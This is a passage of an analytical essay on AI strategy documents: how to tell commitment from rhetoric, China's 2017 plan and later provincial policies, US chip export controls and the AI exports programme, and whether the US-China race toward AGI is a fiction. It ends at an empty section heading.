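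The 45 percent figure does not show that most governments don't think in terms of a race. None of the twelve categories is rivalry, and "competitiveness" already implies somebody to compete with. Half of the countries in the table are European. The study's stated coverage runs to 2025, but the newest strategy in its table dates from September 2021, before ChatGPT and the first US restrictions on AI chips for China, so the study is best read as a description of an earlier and calmer period.

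Software can do some of the sorting, with more noise. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) used a program to group sentences with similar meanings from eight European Union documents. The program produced 227 groups. About 14 percent were too incoherent to interpret, and two specialists had to decide what the rest were about.

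A Chinese example shows both the use and the limits of counting words in policy documents. *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China*, by Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, collects 580 AI policy documents from provincial governments and compares the wording of provincial AI policies with that of the 2017 national plan. Terms for international competition and national competitiveness occur 14 times in the national plan and only 11 times in all the provincial documents, even though the provinces produced much more text. "Defence" occurs 11 times in the national plan and 14 times in the provincial documents, but these counts don't show that the provinces cared about defence as much as Beijing did. Khanal and colleagues went back to the sentences and found that most of the mentions came from provinces such as Shaanxi and Sichuan, which have large arms industries and wanted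 to find uses for AI in them.

Word counts can show what a government chose to mention, how often, and how that differs between authors or over time, but not what a word means in its sentence, whether the author was sincere, or whether anyone acted on the document.

### Telling commitment from rhetoric

For that, a reader can look for five things:

- **Money.** There should be a sum, a source and a year. A promise to "increase investment" has none of these.
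- **Legal force.** Somebody should have to comply, and something should happen if they don't.
- **A responsible body.** One named office should be in charge, so that people know whom to blame.
- **A deadline.** It should apply to something that an outsider can check.
- **A later report on results.** Ideally its author is not the office that did the work.

The report on results deserves the most weight, because a government can satisfy all the other conditions on the day it publishes the strategy. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) similarly treats an official announcement as evidence that somebody has a mandate, and an evaluation as evidence of how a programme operates. It also cautions that ethical language does not by itself show that the people affected by a system have any influence over it.

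### China's plan of 2017

China's State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. The plan sets out three stages, according to *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy.

| Year | Technical goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
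| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading in theory, technology and applications; the world's "primary AI innovation center" | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

The plan opens by calling AI "a new focus of international competition" and proposes to build a "first-mover advantage" for China. It also admits that China lacked high-end chips, major original research and enough top specialists.

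China's State Council wrote *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) mainly for readers inside China. Its cover notice addressed the provincial governments, the ministries and the institutions under the council's direct control, and asked them to "please carefully implement" the plan. *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018), from MacroPolo, a US think tank on the Chinese economy, describes the plan as a wish list of hundreds of items, from smart fisheries to brain-inspired chips. Local officials could pick whatever suited their area and hope for promotion if it went well. A development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI venture fund, and a branch of the Beijing police bought software for tracking people on camera.

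Jeffrey Ding's report for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, found that more than 20 provinces had issued at least 30 AI policies by the end of 2018. Zeng points out that 14 provinces had already announced 20 AI plans in 2015 and 2016, so the later policies were not simply obedience to a central command. Some provinces relabeled their old plans to qualify for central support. Provinces also competed with each other for companies and engineers. Anhui cited other provinces' AI plans, rather than those of the United States, as a main reason for having its own. Eleven provinces set 2020 targets totaling 344 billion yuan, more than twice the national goal, and Zeng considers these targets grossly inflated.

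Zeng concludes that the plan was a loose slogan and that foreigners exaggerated the threat from it. The first claim is convincing, but the second doesn't follow, because a province that subsidises data centres to raise tax revenue adds as much to China's computing capacity as one that does it to beat America. Chinese models now trail the best American ones by a few months, a smaller gap than Zeng's article would suggest. But they come mostly from private companies, which fits Zeng's view of who drives Chinese AI.

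The plan's technical choices fit poorly with the theory of lock-in. The State Council set out five fields for progress by 2020, including swarm intelligence and autonomous systems but not large language models. Google researchers published the network design behind today's frontier models in June 2017, a month before the plan, and Chinese companies later took up large language models as the technology developed.

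On the reader's test, the plan does best on responsibility and deadlines. It names an office and sets three dates, but only the industry targets are easy to check, since nobody has defined "world-leading". The plan cannot be enforced in court. China Justice Observer's database entry, *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), classes it as government policy, and pressure on officials' careers takes the place of penalties. The funding section gives no sum and calls for the use of existing public funds and private capital. Much of the money came from the provinces, several of which committed over 100 billion yuan, according to Khanal and colleagues. A plan can therefore fail the test on money and still lead to a great deal of spending. In China, at least, a reader also needs to apply the test to the provincial and ministry documents that follow.

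The State Council promised annual and mid-term assessments of results. The most prominent public figure is the size of the industry. China's industry minister put the core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026), which would mean that China reached the 2030 target five years early. But the figure depends heavily on what counts as AI. One widely cited estimate that Zeng mentions put the core industry at 57 billion yuan in 2019, and a state research institute put it above 900 billion in 2024, according to the Hangzhou government's *China's core AI industry poised to surpass 1 tln yuan this year* (2025). That increase would require growth of about 74 percent a year, but the institute reported 24 percent for 2024, so part of the rise is probably a change in definition. Shanghai claims over 550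 billion yuan for 2025, nearly half of the national total, in the city government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026).

Many readers in Washington thought the plan was much firmer than it was. MacroPolo reported that Eric Schmidt, who had run Google, cited it as proof that China threatened to overtake the United States, and that senior military officers used it as evidence that America was falling behind in a new space race. A 2019 report for the US Congress, quoted by Zeng, said that most analysts saw an advantage for China in its "unified, whole-of-government effort". These readers were right that the plan was openly ambitious, but wrong that China's effort was unified. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, written by the plan's translators, warned against this reading early on, saying the plan was "not a moonshot" and comparing it to a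 list for Santa.

China's State Council justified its AI plan partly by pointing to the strategies of "major developed countries", and the United States had published an AI research plan in October 2016. By 2018 American lawmakers and experts were calling for a national strategy, often citing China's plan as a reason. In February 2019 President Trump signed an executive order on maintaining American leadership in AI.

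## What US strategy documents set out to win

US strategy documents since 2019 nearly all treat China as the rival, but they differ on how to beat it. From 2021 to January 2025 the main aim was denial, which meant keeping the best AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. Since July 2025 the main aim has been diffusion, which means getting as many countries as possible to build on American AI. Washington has continued to pursue denial as well. In the week of 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to chips and picked the first American AI packages it would promote abroad.

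| Document | Goal | Named rival | Offer to allies | India and the Indo-Pacific | Carried out by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI, final report (March 2021) | Win the technology competition; stay two chip generations ahead | China | A coalition of democracies on technology | A formal technology alliance with India | Subsidies for US chip factories; a looser initiative with India |
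| Chip controls (October 2022) | Keep advanced chips and chip-making machines from China | China | None | Pressure on Japan to restrict its own exports | In force, after many changes |
| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Keep the largest AI data centres in the US and allied countries | China and other states under US arms embargoes | Chips without quotas for 18 allies | Japan in the top tier; India and most of Southeast Asia under quotas | Never enforced; rescinded in November 2026 |
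| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Win the race; global dominance | China | The full American technology stack | No separate policy | An export programme |
| Order on exporting the technology stack (July 2025) | Spread American AI | "Adversaries" | Packages with government support | No separate policy | 33 packages chosen |
| National Security Strategy (late 2025) | US technology and standards lead the world | China, mostly as an economic competitor | Trade and technology, in return for more defence spending | India should contribute more to the region's security | India in a US-led supply-chain group |

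### Keeping chips from China

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, in 2018. In its final report in March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was unprepared for the AI era and had to win the competition with China. It wanted the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips. To keep that lead, it recommended subsidies for domestic factories and an effort to persuade the Netherlands and Japan to refuse China their best lithography machines. Congress approved about $52 billion for the chip industry the following year. The commission's proposal for a formal technology alliance with India led to a looser 2023 initiative on critical technologies, run by the two countries' national security advisers.

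A two-generation lead is a relative goal, since China can advance as long as the United States does too. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said such a lead was no longer enough and that the country should keep as large a lead as possible. Three weeks later the Commerce Department issued its chip controls.

The controls set a performance threshold above which exporters need a licence to sell a chip to China. They also cover foreign-made chips and bar Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip plants without a licence. Nvidia responded with slower chips that stayed just under the threshold. The Commerce Department lowered the threshold in October 2023, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to stay under it. By then officials also worried that chips could reach China through other countries, so they required licences for exports to more than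 forty of them.

The Biden administration extended this reasoning to the whole world in its last full week. The AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers:

- **Tier 1** was the United States and 18 allies, among them Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Buyers there faced no quota.
- **Tier 2** was most of the world, including India, Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Vietnam and the Philippines. Each country could import roughly 50,000 top-end chips between 2025 and 2027. A government could double that by signing a security agreement with Washington, and companies that met strict security standards could apply for more.
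- **Tier 3** was the countries under US arms embargoes. It included China and Russia and, in Southeast Asia, Myanmar and Cambodia. Applicants there could expect a refusal.

The rule also limited American cloud companies to placing at most 7 percent of their AI computing capacity in any single Tier 2 country. It created the first export control on the weights of the most powerful closed models. Biden's officials wanted to keep the training of frontier models in the United States and its closest partner countries, while allowing other countries enough chips for ordinary use.

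India was the only member of the Quad, a security grouping with the United States, Japan and Australia, outside the top tier. In trade talks in the spring of 2025, its negotiators asked for the same access to sensitive technology that Britain, Australia and Japan had. Singapore, which hosts US warships, was also in the second tier. Malaysia had the most to lose in the short run, because foreign companies were building one of the world's fastest-growing clusters of data centres in the state of Johor. The European Commission complained that the tiers split the EU's members. The AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the industry, describes the American companies Nvidia and Oracle as "deeply unhappy" about losing markets.

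In May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The announcement came amid protests from industry and partner governments, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). No full replacement followed. The rule formally remained in place for another year and a half, and companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

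The quota on India's chip imports never took effect, so it could have obstructed only plans, although Raja Mohan writes in *India and the United States* that it capped imports and obstructed the training of large models. It was also well above India's needs at the time, since the government's computing programme had lined up fewer than 19,000 chips in January 2025. But developers already used 100,000 chips or more in a single cluster for frontier training, and a country with 50,000 for three years could not have competed at that level. The quota would have left room for Indian hospitals and banks to use AI, but very little for an Indian company to rival OpenAI. Indian officials could reasonably object to that even if no such company existed.

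### Getting other countries to use American AI

Within days of taking office in January 2025, President Trump signed an order making it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order did not define dominance. His AI Action Plan of July 2025, which has "Winning the Race" on its cover, called for faster building and less regulation at home, and for exporting American chips, models, software and standards to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". The reasoning is that if American companies don't supply other countries with AI, Chinese companies will. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said market share was the test of who was winning.

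The Action Plan sets out to win a race for markets. It treats American chips in Jakarta as a gain, whereas the Diffusion Rule treated chips there as a risk and kept count of them.

The plan also kept the older aim, calling for stricter enforcement of chip controls and for pressure on allies whose companies sell China what American companies may not. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes the plan as a simplified version of Biden's tiers that creates zones of influence without calling them that. It argues that poorer countries will lease access to AI platforms instead of gaining the know-how that once let China catch up. The argument about leasing is strong, but the comparison with the tiers is weaker, at least from New Delhi's perspective. Biden's officials assigned each country a rank, whereas a government can join Trump's alliance by buying American AI.

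The National Security Strategy of late 2025 added little on AI. It said that US technology and standards, especially in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, should drive the world forward. In Asia, its priorities were the economic contest with China and deterring a war over Taiwan, and it asked allies to spend more on defence. Its brief passage on India said that Washington should improve commercial and other relations so that New Delhi contributes more to Indo-Pacific security, including through the Quad. It also listed peace between India and Pakistan among Trump's achievements, a claim that India rejects. The strategy sought India's help but made no particular offer on technology. The offers came in February 2026, when India joined Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain group, and signed an AI partnership with the United States.

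### How an export package works

On the day he published the Action Plan, Trump signed an order telling the Commerce Department to promote the export of complete American AI systems. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the rules of the resulting programme.

Companies assemble the packages, and the government chooses among them. An American company acts as "anchor member", files the proposal and takes responsibility for it. It must find partners to cover five layers: hardware and cloud services, data pipelines, AI models, security, and applications for fields such as health or farming. The consortium must name at least one target country or region and the foreign competitors there, but it does not need a buyer. Proposals tend to do better where American involvement could sway a buyer against Chinese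 technology.

At least 51 percent of the hardware's value should come from the United States. That could be difficult for a package built on Nvidia chips, which contain Taiwanese processors and Korean memory, but the call does not automatically disqualify proposals that fall short. The ban on Chinese participants is much stricter. No company from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China, may be a member, subcontractor or local partner.

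The Commerce Secretary then consults the State Department, the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the White House science office, and decides whether the package is in the national interest. Commerce accepts every proposal that it finds to be in the national interest, without ranking them.

US diplomats show foreign buyers a menu of the chosen packages. A package's members may get introductions to ministers, faster handling of export licences and referrals to federal lenders, but none of this help is guaranteed, nor is the licence itself. The government has not set aside a fund for the packages. Applicants can ask for loans, loan guarantees, equity or political risk insurance, which in practice come from bodies such as the Export-Import Bank and the US International Development Finance Corporation. Each body applies its own lending standards. The buyer and private investors pay for whatever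 the federal lenders don't cover.

The buyer signs an ordinary commercial contract and accepts some political conditions. It must follow US export rules on who may use the chips and for what, even after delivery. The package includes security measures based on American or comparable standards, and it excludes Chinese open-weight models, even though they are the strongest available. The call does not require a buyer to give up Chinese suppliers elsewhere, so one Indonesian ministry could buy an American package while another uses Alibaba's cloud.

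Companies submitted 78 applications by the end of June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). In November Commerce chose 33, including one with the software company Salesforce, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). (US agencies now write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of AI, as an executive order requires.) Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply with a package for a specific foreign deal.

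Sixteen months after the order, the programme has produced a list of approved sellers. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned in June that it might become a way of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. The programme's design gives their warning some support, since Commerce does not limit the number of packages and a firm such as Salesforce was selling abroad long before it had a government label. A fair test would be whether the programme can use a federal loan to help win a contract in a country that was leaning towards Huawei. The biggest diffusion deal of the autumn was with Qatar, a rich Gulf state that would hardly have needed help to pay. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) promises chip exports worth tens of billions of dollars.

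### What Washington means by AI sovereignty

Buyers often want control over their own AI, which the packages seem to rule out. US officials respond by defining sovereignty differently. In Raja Mohan's account, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, describes "AI sovereignty" as partners combining US technology with local data, languages and national champions (a country's leading firms). Under this definition, India could use American chips, clouds and models and still count as sovereign, as long as Indian companies supplied the data and built the services on top.

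Nvidia had already coined the term "sovereign AI", according to the AI Now Institute, for a nation's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and businesses. Nvidia stands to sell the chips for that infrastructure. Its definition requires the country to own the machines, but Kratsios's does not.

There is a reasonable case for his definition. Even the United States does not control every layer, and a hospital in Chennai will probably get more, years earlier, from a leading American model adapted to Tamil than from a weaker national one. But people who worry about sovereignty usually want to know who can switch the system off, which the definition does not address. The US cut-off of two frontier models in June 2026 showed that this worry was realistic.

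The export programme leaves limited room for national champions. A foreign company may be the main hardware supplier or provide the models only in packages for its own country, and only in "exceptional cases" where the Commerce Secretary finds that this serves the American national interest. As a national champion, a Japanese developer could provide the models in a package for Japan but not in one for Indonesia. Foreign companies can more easily supply data, security and applications, where the main condition is that they have no ties to a country of concern. These layers are the easiest for a buyer to replace and give it the least leverage.

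The November 2026 chip rule goes against even this modest version of sovereignty in parts of Southeast Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that they end up in China. Subsidiaries of American companies are exempt if the exporters file reports. Amazon can therefore install chips in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian company that wants to own the same chips there has to apply for one. The exemption has a security reason, since Washington can punish American parent companies more easily. But the rule makes local ownership, which most people would call the more sovereign option, slower and less certain. India is not on the list, and its companies now have easier access to chips than Singapore's.

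### Selling chips to China while denying them

Denial and diffusion conflict when the customer is Chinese. A government can still pursue both by refusing to sell chips to China and selling them to everyone else, which is roughly what the Action Plan proposed.

Supporters of denying China chips have a reason beyond the race to AGI, since extra chips would also help Alibaba and Tencent sell cloud services in countries where Washington wants American services to win. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued for selling in July 2025, saying he wanted to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". The remark, quoted in Phenomenal World, angered officials in China, where people remember the opium trade.

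Phenomenal World also argues that DeepSeek's R1 proved the controls futile, because either they worked and Chinese companies can innovate without American chips, or they failed and DeepSeek got the chips illegally. But DeepSeek reported training its base model on about 2,000 H800s, one of the slower chips that Nvidia had legally sold to China before October 2023. The controls had allowed a good model and may still have prevented a larger one. They are better judged by how much they delay Chinese developers than by whether those developers ever succeed.

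The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China, Clearing Nvidia and AMD*. After meeting Xi Jinping that autumn, Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200. Since January 2026, the Commerce Department has reviewed applications to export it case by case. The chips go from Taiwan to the United States, where the government collects a 25 percent tariff, and then to China. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

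The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licence records on 19 November 2026. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reported that Commerce had approved about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips companies had asked for. Tencent and its subsidiaries could buy 150,000. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military, though the Pentagon added some buyers only after Commerce had approved their licences.

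Far fewer chips seem to have reached Chinese data centres. In July a Commerce official told Congress that exports of the H200 had been "minimal". Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the three months to 25 October. At around $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved. In November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that shipments had stopped and gave no reason. According to Reuters reporting carried by AsiaOne, Beijing withheld approval for large imports while about 600,000 H200s waited in Hong Kong. That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's, because 600,000 chips would be worth several times what the company reported selling in the quarter. Both figures suggest that Chinese officials were limiting the trade more than American ones were.

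That counts against Lutnick's theory, which depends on the customer continuing to buy. The theory may hold better for countries with no chip industry of their own, but US diplomats would find that hard to say when they present the packages.

The November rule targeted another way for Chinese companies to get computing power, renting chips in foreign data centres, which the old controls barely covered. Suppliers now need a licence for chips bound for any data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 chips, a small fraction of a frontier training cluster. Recommendation systems for online shops and social networks are exempt.

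The Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for sale to Chinese companies, then required those companies to get a licence before renting 800 in Malaysia. A split within the government may partly explain this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations says in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) that they had never seen such a thing. The bureau's chief, by contrast, had been pushing staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people quoted anonymously in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

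The two decisions would be consistent if Washington's policy were to sell China older chips and deny it newer ones, wherever the chips are located. The H200 belongs to an older generation of Nvidia chips, and Trump kept the newer Blackwell and Rubin generations out of the deal with Xi, but Chinese companies could still rent Blackwell chips abroad. Such a policy would also return Washington to roughly what the commission wanted in 2021, a two-generation lead, after four years of seeking the largest lead possible. However, no US strategy document states this goal, and the rule requires licences for rented H200s as well as for newer chips.

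Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The Commerce Department will decide case by case, as it did with the H200, so how much Chinese companies lose will depend on those decisions.

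## Whether the race with China is a fiction

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge who works on the risks and governance of frontier AI, doubts that China is running the same race as the United States, as US strategy documents assume. His paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* argues that the story of a US-Chinese race to global dominance through AI began as a fiction and in important respects still is one. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win", he writes in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote. He sees a race to AGI only between American companies.

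His argument has five steps:

1. American companies and officials have done most to promote the story of a race to AGI, and many of them gain from it.
2. Chinese state documents do not make it a goal to reach AGI first.
3. China spends its money and organises its industry in ways that suit wide use of AI, not a dash for AGI.
4. The race to a decisive strategic advantage is therefore largely a fiction.
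5. If enough people believe in the race, it may become real.

In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 article written with the researcher Kristy Loke for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that rivalry between the United States and China is inevitable for now. He also finds it plausible that a developer could one day make its lead permanent. A believer in the dominance doctrine can therefore agree with him, because the dispute is about China's aims.

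### Who promoted the story

The main evidence comes from *When the Chips are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. They trace how technology companies talked about China from 2017 to 2025 and which policies the companies sought by doing so. Liu describes the cases in a companion article for Transformer, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on advertisements, white papers, testimony to Congress and interviews.

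The story of an AI race with China spread quickly after China published its AI plan in 2017. According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI sought billions in public money that year and warned US intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about a scandal over Facebook users' data, he warned that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell software to the military, told the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts, though the timing alone doesn't show that their warnings caused the increase.

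Under President Biden, officials adopted the dominance doctrine and the idea that AGI could arrive soon and suddenly. Transformer traces this less to companies seeking contracts than to a network of researchers and foundations, including the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Many of these people were probably sincere. Some also had, or would soon have, money at stake. Shortly after Leopold Aschenbrenner published his essay calling for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and power, he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. It reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

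In 2025 companies used the story of a race with China mostly to argue against regulation. OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times and brings it into every policy proposal, including looser copyright limits on training data. The copyright argument has some merit, since a Chinese competitor that ignores copyright does have an advantage, but an author might still ask why national security requires using her novels without payment. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had already paid for a website warning that a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, describes Washington's habit as "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

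However, Anthropic called for tighter chip controls to keep America ahead of China, while Nvidia called for looser ones for the same stated reason. A single industry interest can't explain these opposing demands. It looks more as if people in Washington had learned which argument worked. By May 2025 both parties were using it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Senate hearing at which the Republican Ted Cruz said America "has to beat China" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China".

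The companion article discloses its own funding ties. The main funder of Transformer, which Hashim edits, is Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy that works on global catastrophic risks. It also funds the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. The foundation helped fund RAND and CSET, once gave OpenAI $30 million, and has close links with Anthropic. It has therefore supported both people who spread the idea of a race to AGI and people who now attack it, which makes a simple charge of bias hard to sustain. Still, a funder that worries about catastrophic risks would welcome the conclusion that America has time to be careful.

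A study of Congress gives weaker support. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted short passages by theme and found that industry witnesses and senators shared three ideas: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies build AI that carries American values and the country must protect their lead. Leach calls the third idea AI nationalism.

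The quotations don't show the order Leach describes, in which industry witnesses laid out the nationalist idea and senators then adopted it. At the first hearing, Senator Chris Coons worried aloud about AI that would reinforce the values of the Chinese Communist Party. The Nvidia executive whom Leach quotes on preserving the US lead didn't testify until the third. Industry also dominated the hearings less heavily than Leach suggests, supplying ten of either 16 or 21 witnesses (the paper gives both totals).

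The case studies show that American companies and officials spread the story, and that many of them profited. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's stronger claim that the narrative of a race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". American examples can't establish that without a similar search of Chinese sources. And if "race" means any contest between states over AI, the claim is wrong, since China's own 2017 plan referred to international competition and a first-mover advantage.

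Rendall and colleagues compare the technology lobby to earlier groups that had inside knowledge, profited from confrontation and exaggerated foreign threats. The American "missile gap" of the late 1950s is a fair example. Politicians and air force officers claimed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, when the United States was ahead. But the Soviet Union did have such missiles, and it later built more. A group that profits from a claim can still be right, so we need evidence from China to judge whether the race is real.

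### What the Chinese documents aim at

China's State Council published guidelines for the AI+ Initiative in August 2025, instructing ministries and provinces to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and international cooperation. The headline targets are for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. According to Transformer, the guidelines never mention AGI or superintelligence. Their most urgent aims are to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population.

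The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature passed in March 2026, is a harder case. The economist Martin Chorzempa, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan. One passage promises to encourage work on AI agents, robots and other technologies and to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", as translated in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

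Readers disagree about the meaning of half a sentence in some 140 pages. The post that translates it suggests that Chinese officials probably don't grasp how important AGI is. They may equally understand the idea and be unconvinced. Johanna Costigan, another contributor to DigiChina, points out that the government's work report for 2026 omits AGI, so officials seem to regard it as a pursuit for researchers over several years. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, also translates as "general-purpose AI", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a machine as capable as people. A Chinese official who uses the term may therefore not mean what Altman means by AGI.

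Costigan thinks this clause is as close as the plan comes to AGI, but the plan's list of frontier research also includes, under brain science, building a brain-inspired system with general intelligence. The Politburo, the party's top leadership, had already called for attention to the development of general AI in April 2023, and the city of Beijing published measures to promote it the following month. AGI is no longer absent from China's national documents, but none of them sets a date for it or tells anyone to get there before the Americans.

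Chinese planners do write about competition. Chorzempa finds military metaphors in the plan, such as storming fortified positions, and talk of winning the "strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition". He finds its tone strikingly similar to that of the US Action Plan. Janes, a publisher of defence intelligence, reports that the plan puts AI and autonomous systems at the centre of military modernisation. Chinese officials have also become more confident. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) quotes the researcher Meicen Sun, who recalls that five years earlier officials mostly worried about falling too far behind the United States.

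The same article reports that China promised "extraordinary measures" to become a world leader in AI and other technologies, which sounds like a crash programme. In the plan, the phrase applies to breakthroughs in fields where China depends on foreign suppliers, such as chips, machine tools, basic software and advanced materials. AI models aren't among the examples, although better chips would help Chinese companies train them. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* likewise finds that the plan favours broad deployment over an exclusive focus on the frontier. China's leaders mainly want independence from American suppliers, industrial strength and a modern army, but they don't describe a single invention that would decide all three.

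The documents probably reflect Beijing's real aim, because a five-year plan has to tell thousands of local officials and company managers what to pursue. The United States did not announce the Manhattan Project in a budget, but a secret programme on the scale of American frontier training would need enormous numbers of chips and several power stations' worth of electricity, which are difficult to hide from suppliers and satellites.

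More likely, the documents lag behind events, as happened with the 2017 plan and large language models. A leader who becomes convinced that AGI is near does not have to wait for the next five-year plan in 2031. The documents are therefore good evidence of what Beijing wanted in 2025 and early 2026, but much weaker evidence of what it will want in 2028.

### What Chinese laboratories want

Several heads of Chinese AI companies openly say they want to build AGI, including Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and the leaders of Zhipu AI (now also known as Z.AI) and Alibaba. Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, has called AGI his company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Amadori and colleagues.

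Transformer replies that these companies spend only a fraction of what their Western competitors do, citing the roughly $2 billion Zhipu raised from investors against the $13 billion Microsoft alone put into OpenAI. Zhipu is a convenient choice for that comparison, because Alibaba is much richer. In February 2025, Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That was still far less than the American giants were spending, but it is a serious sum, and Alibaba's chief says he is pursuing AGI.

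Chinese researchers disagree more than American ones about how to reach AGI. The usual view in Silicon Valley is that more compute and larger language models will lead to it. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts this. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, argue that true AGI must be embodied, meaning that it acts in the physical world. According to The Wire China, most of China's influential policy advisers regard today's methods as promising but probably inadequate, and don't expect AGI soon.

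Graham Webster of Stanford University does not find in China the heroic American story in which one laboratory crosses a threshold and opens a new era. Americans often assume that the story is universal. Beijing claimed Taiwan decades before AI chips existed, but Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, complains in a letter quoted by the Lowy Institute that people insist it wants the island for those chips, and that they do so only in San Francisco.

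However, people can doubt the American route to AGI and still believe that AGI is possible. If Zhu is right that AGI needs a body, a country that fills its factories with robots would gather the experience and data that matter most. Chinese planners now rank embodied AI alongside quantum technology and nuclear fusion. The policies that Ó hÉigeartaigh reads as a preference for adoption could therefore turn out to be another route to AGI. Most Chinese officials probably don't see them that way and want robots because the workforce is shrinking, but the evidence on robotics fits both interpretations.

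### Money, chips and secrecy

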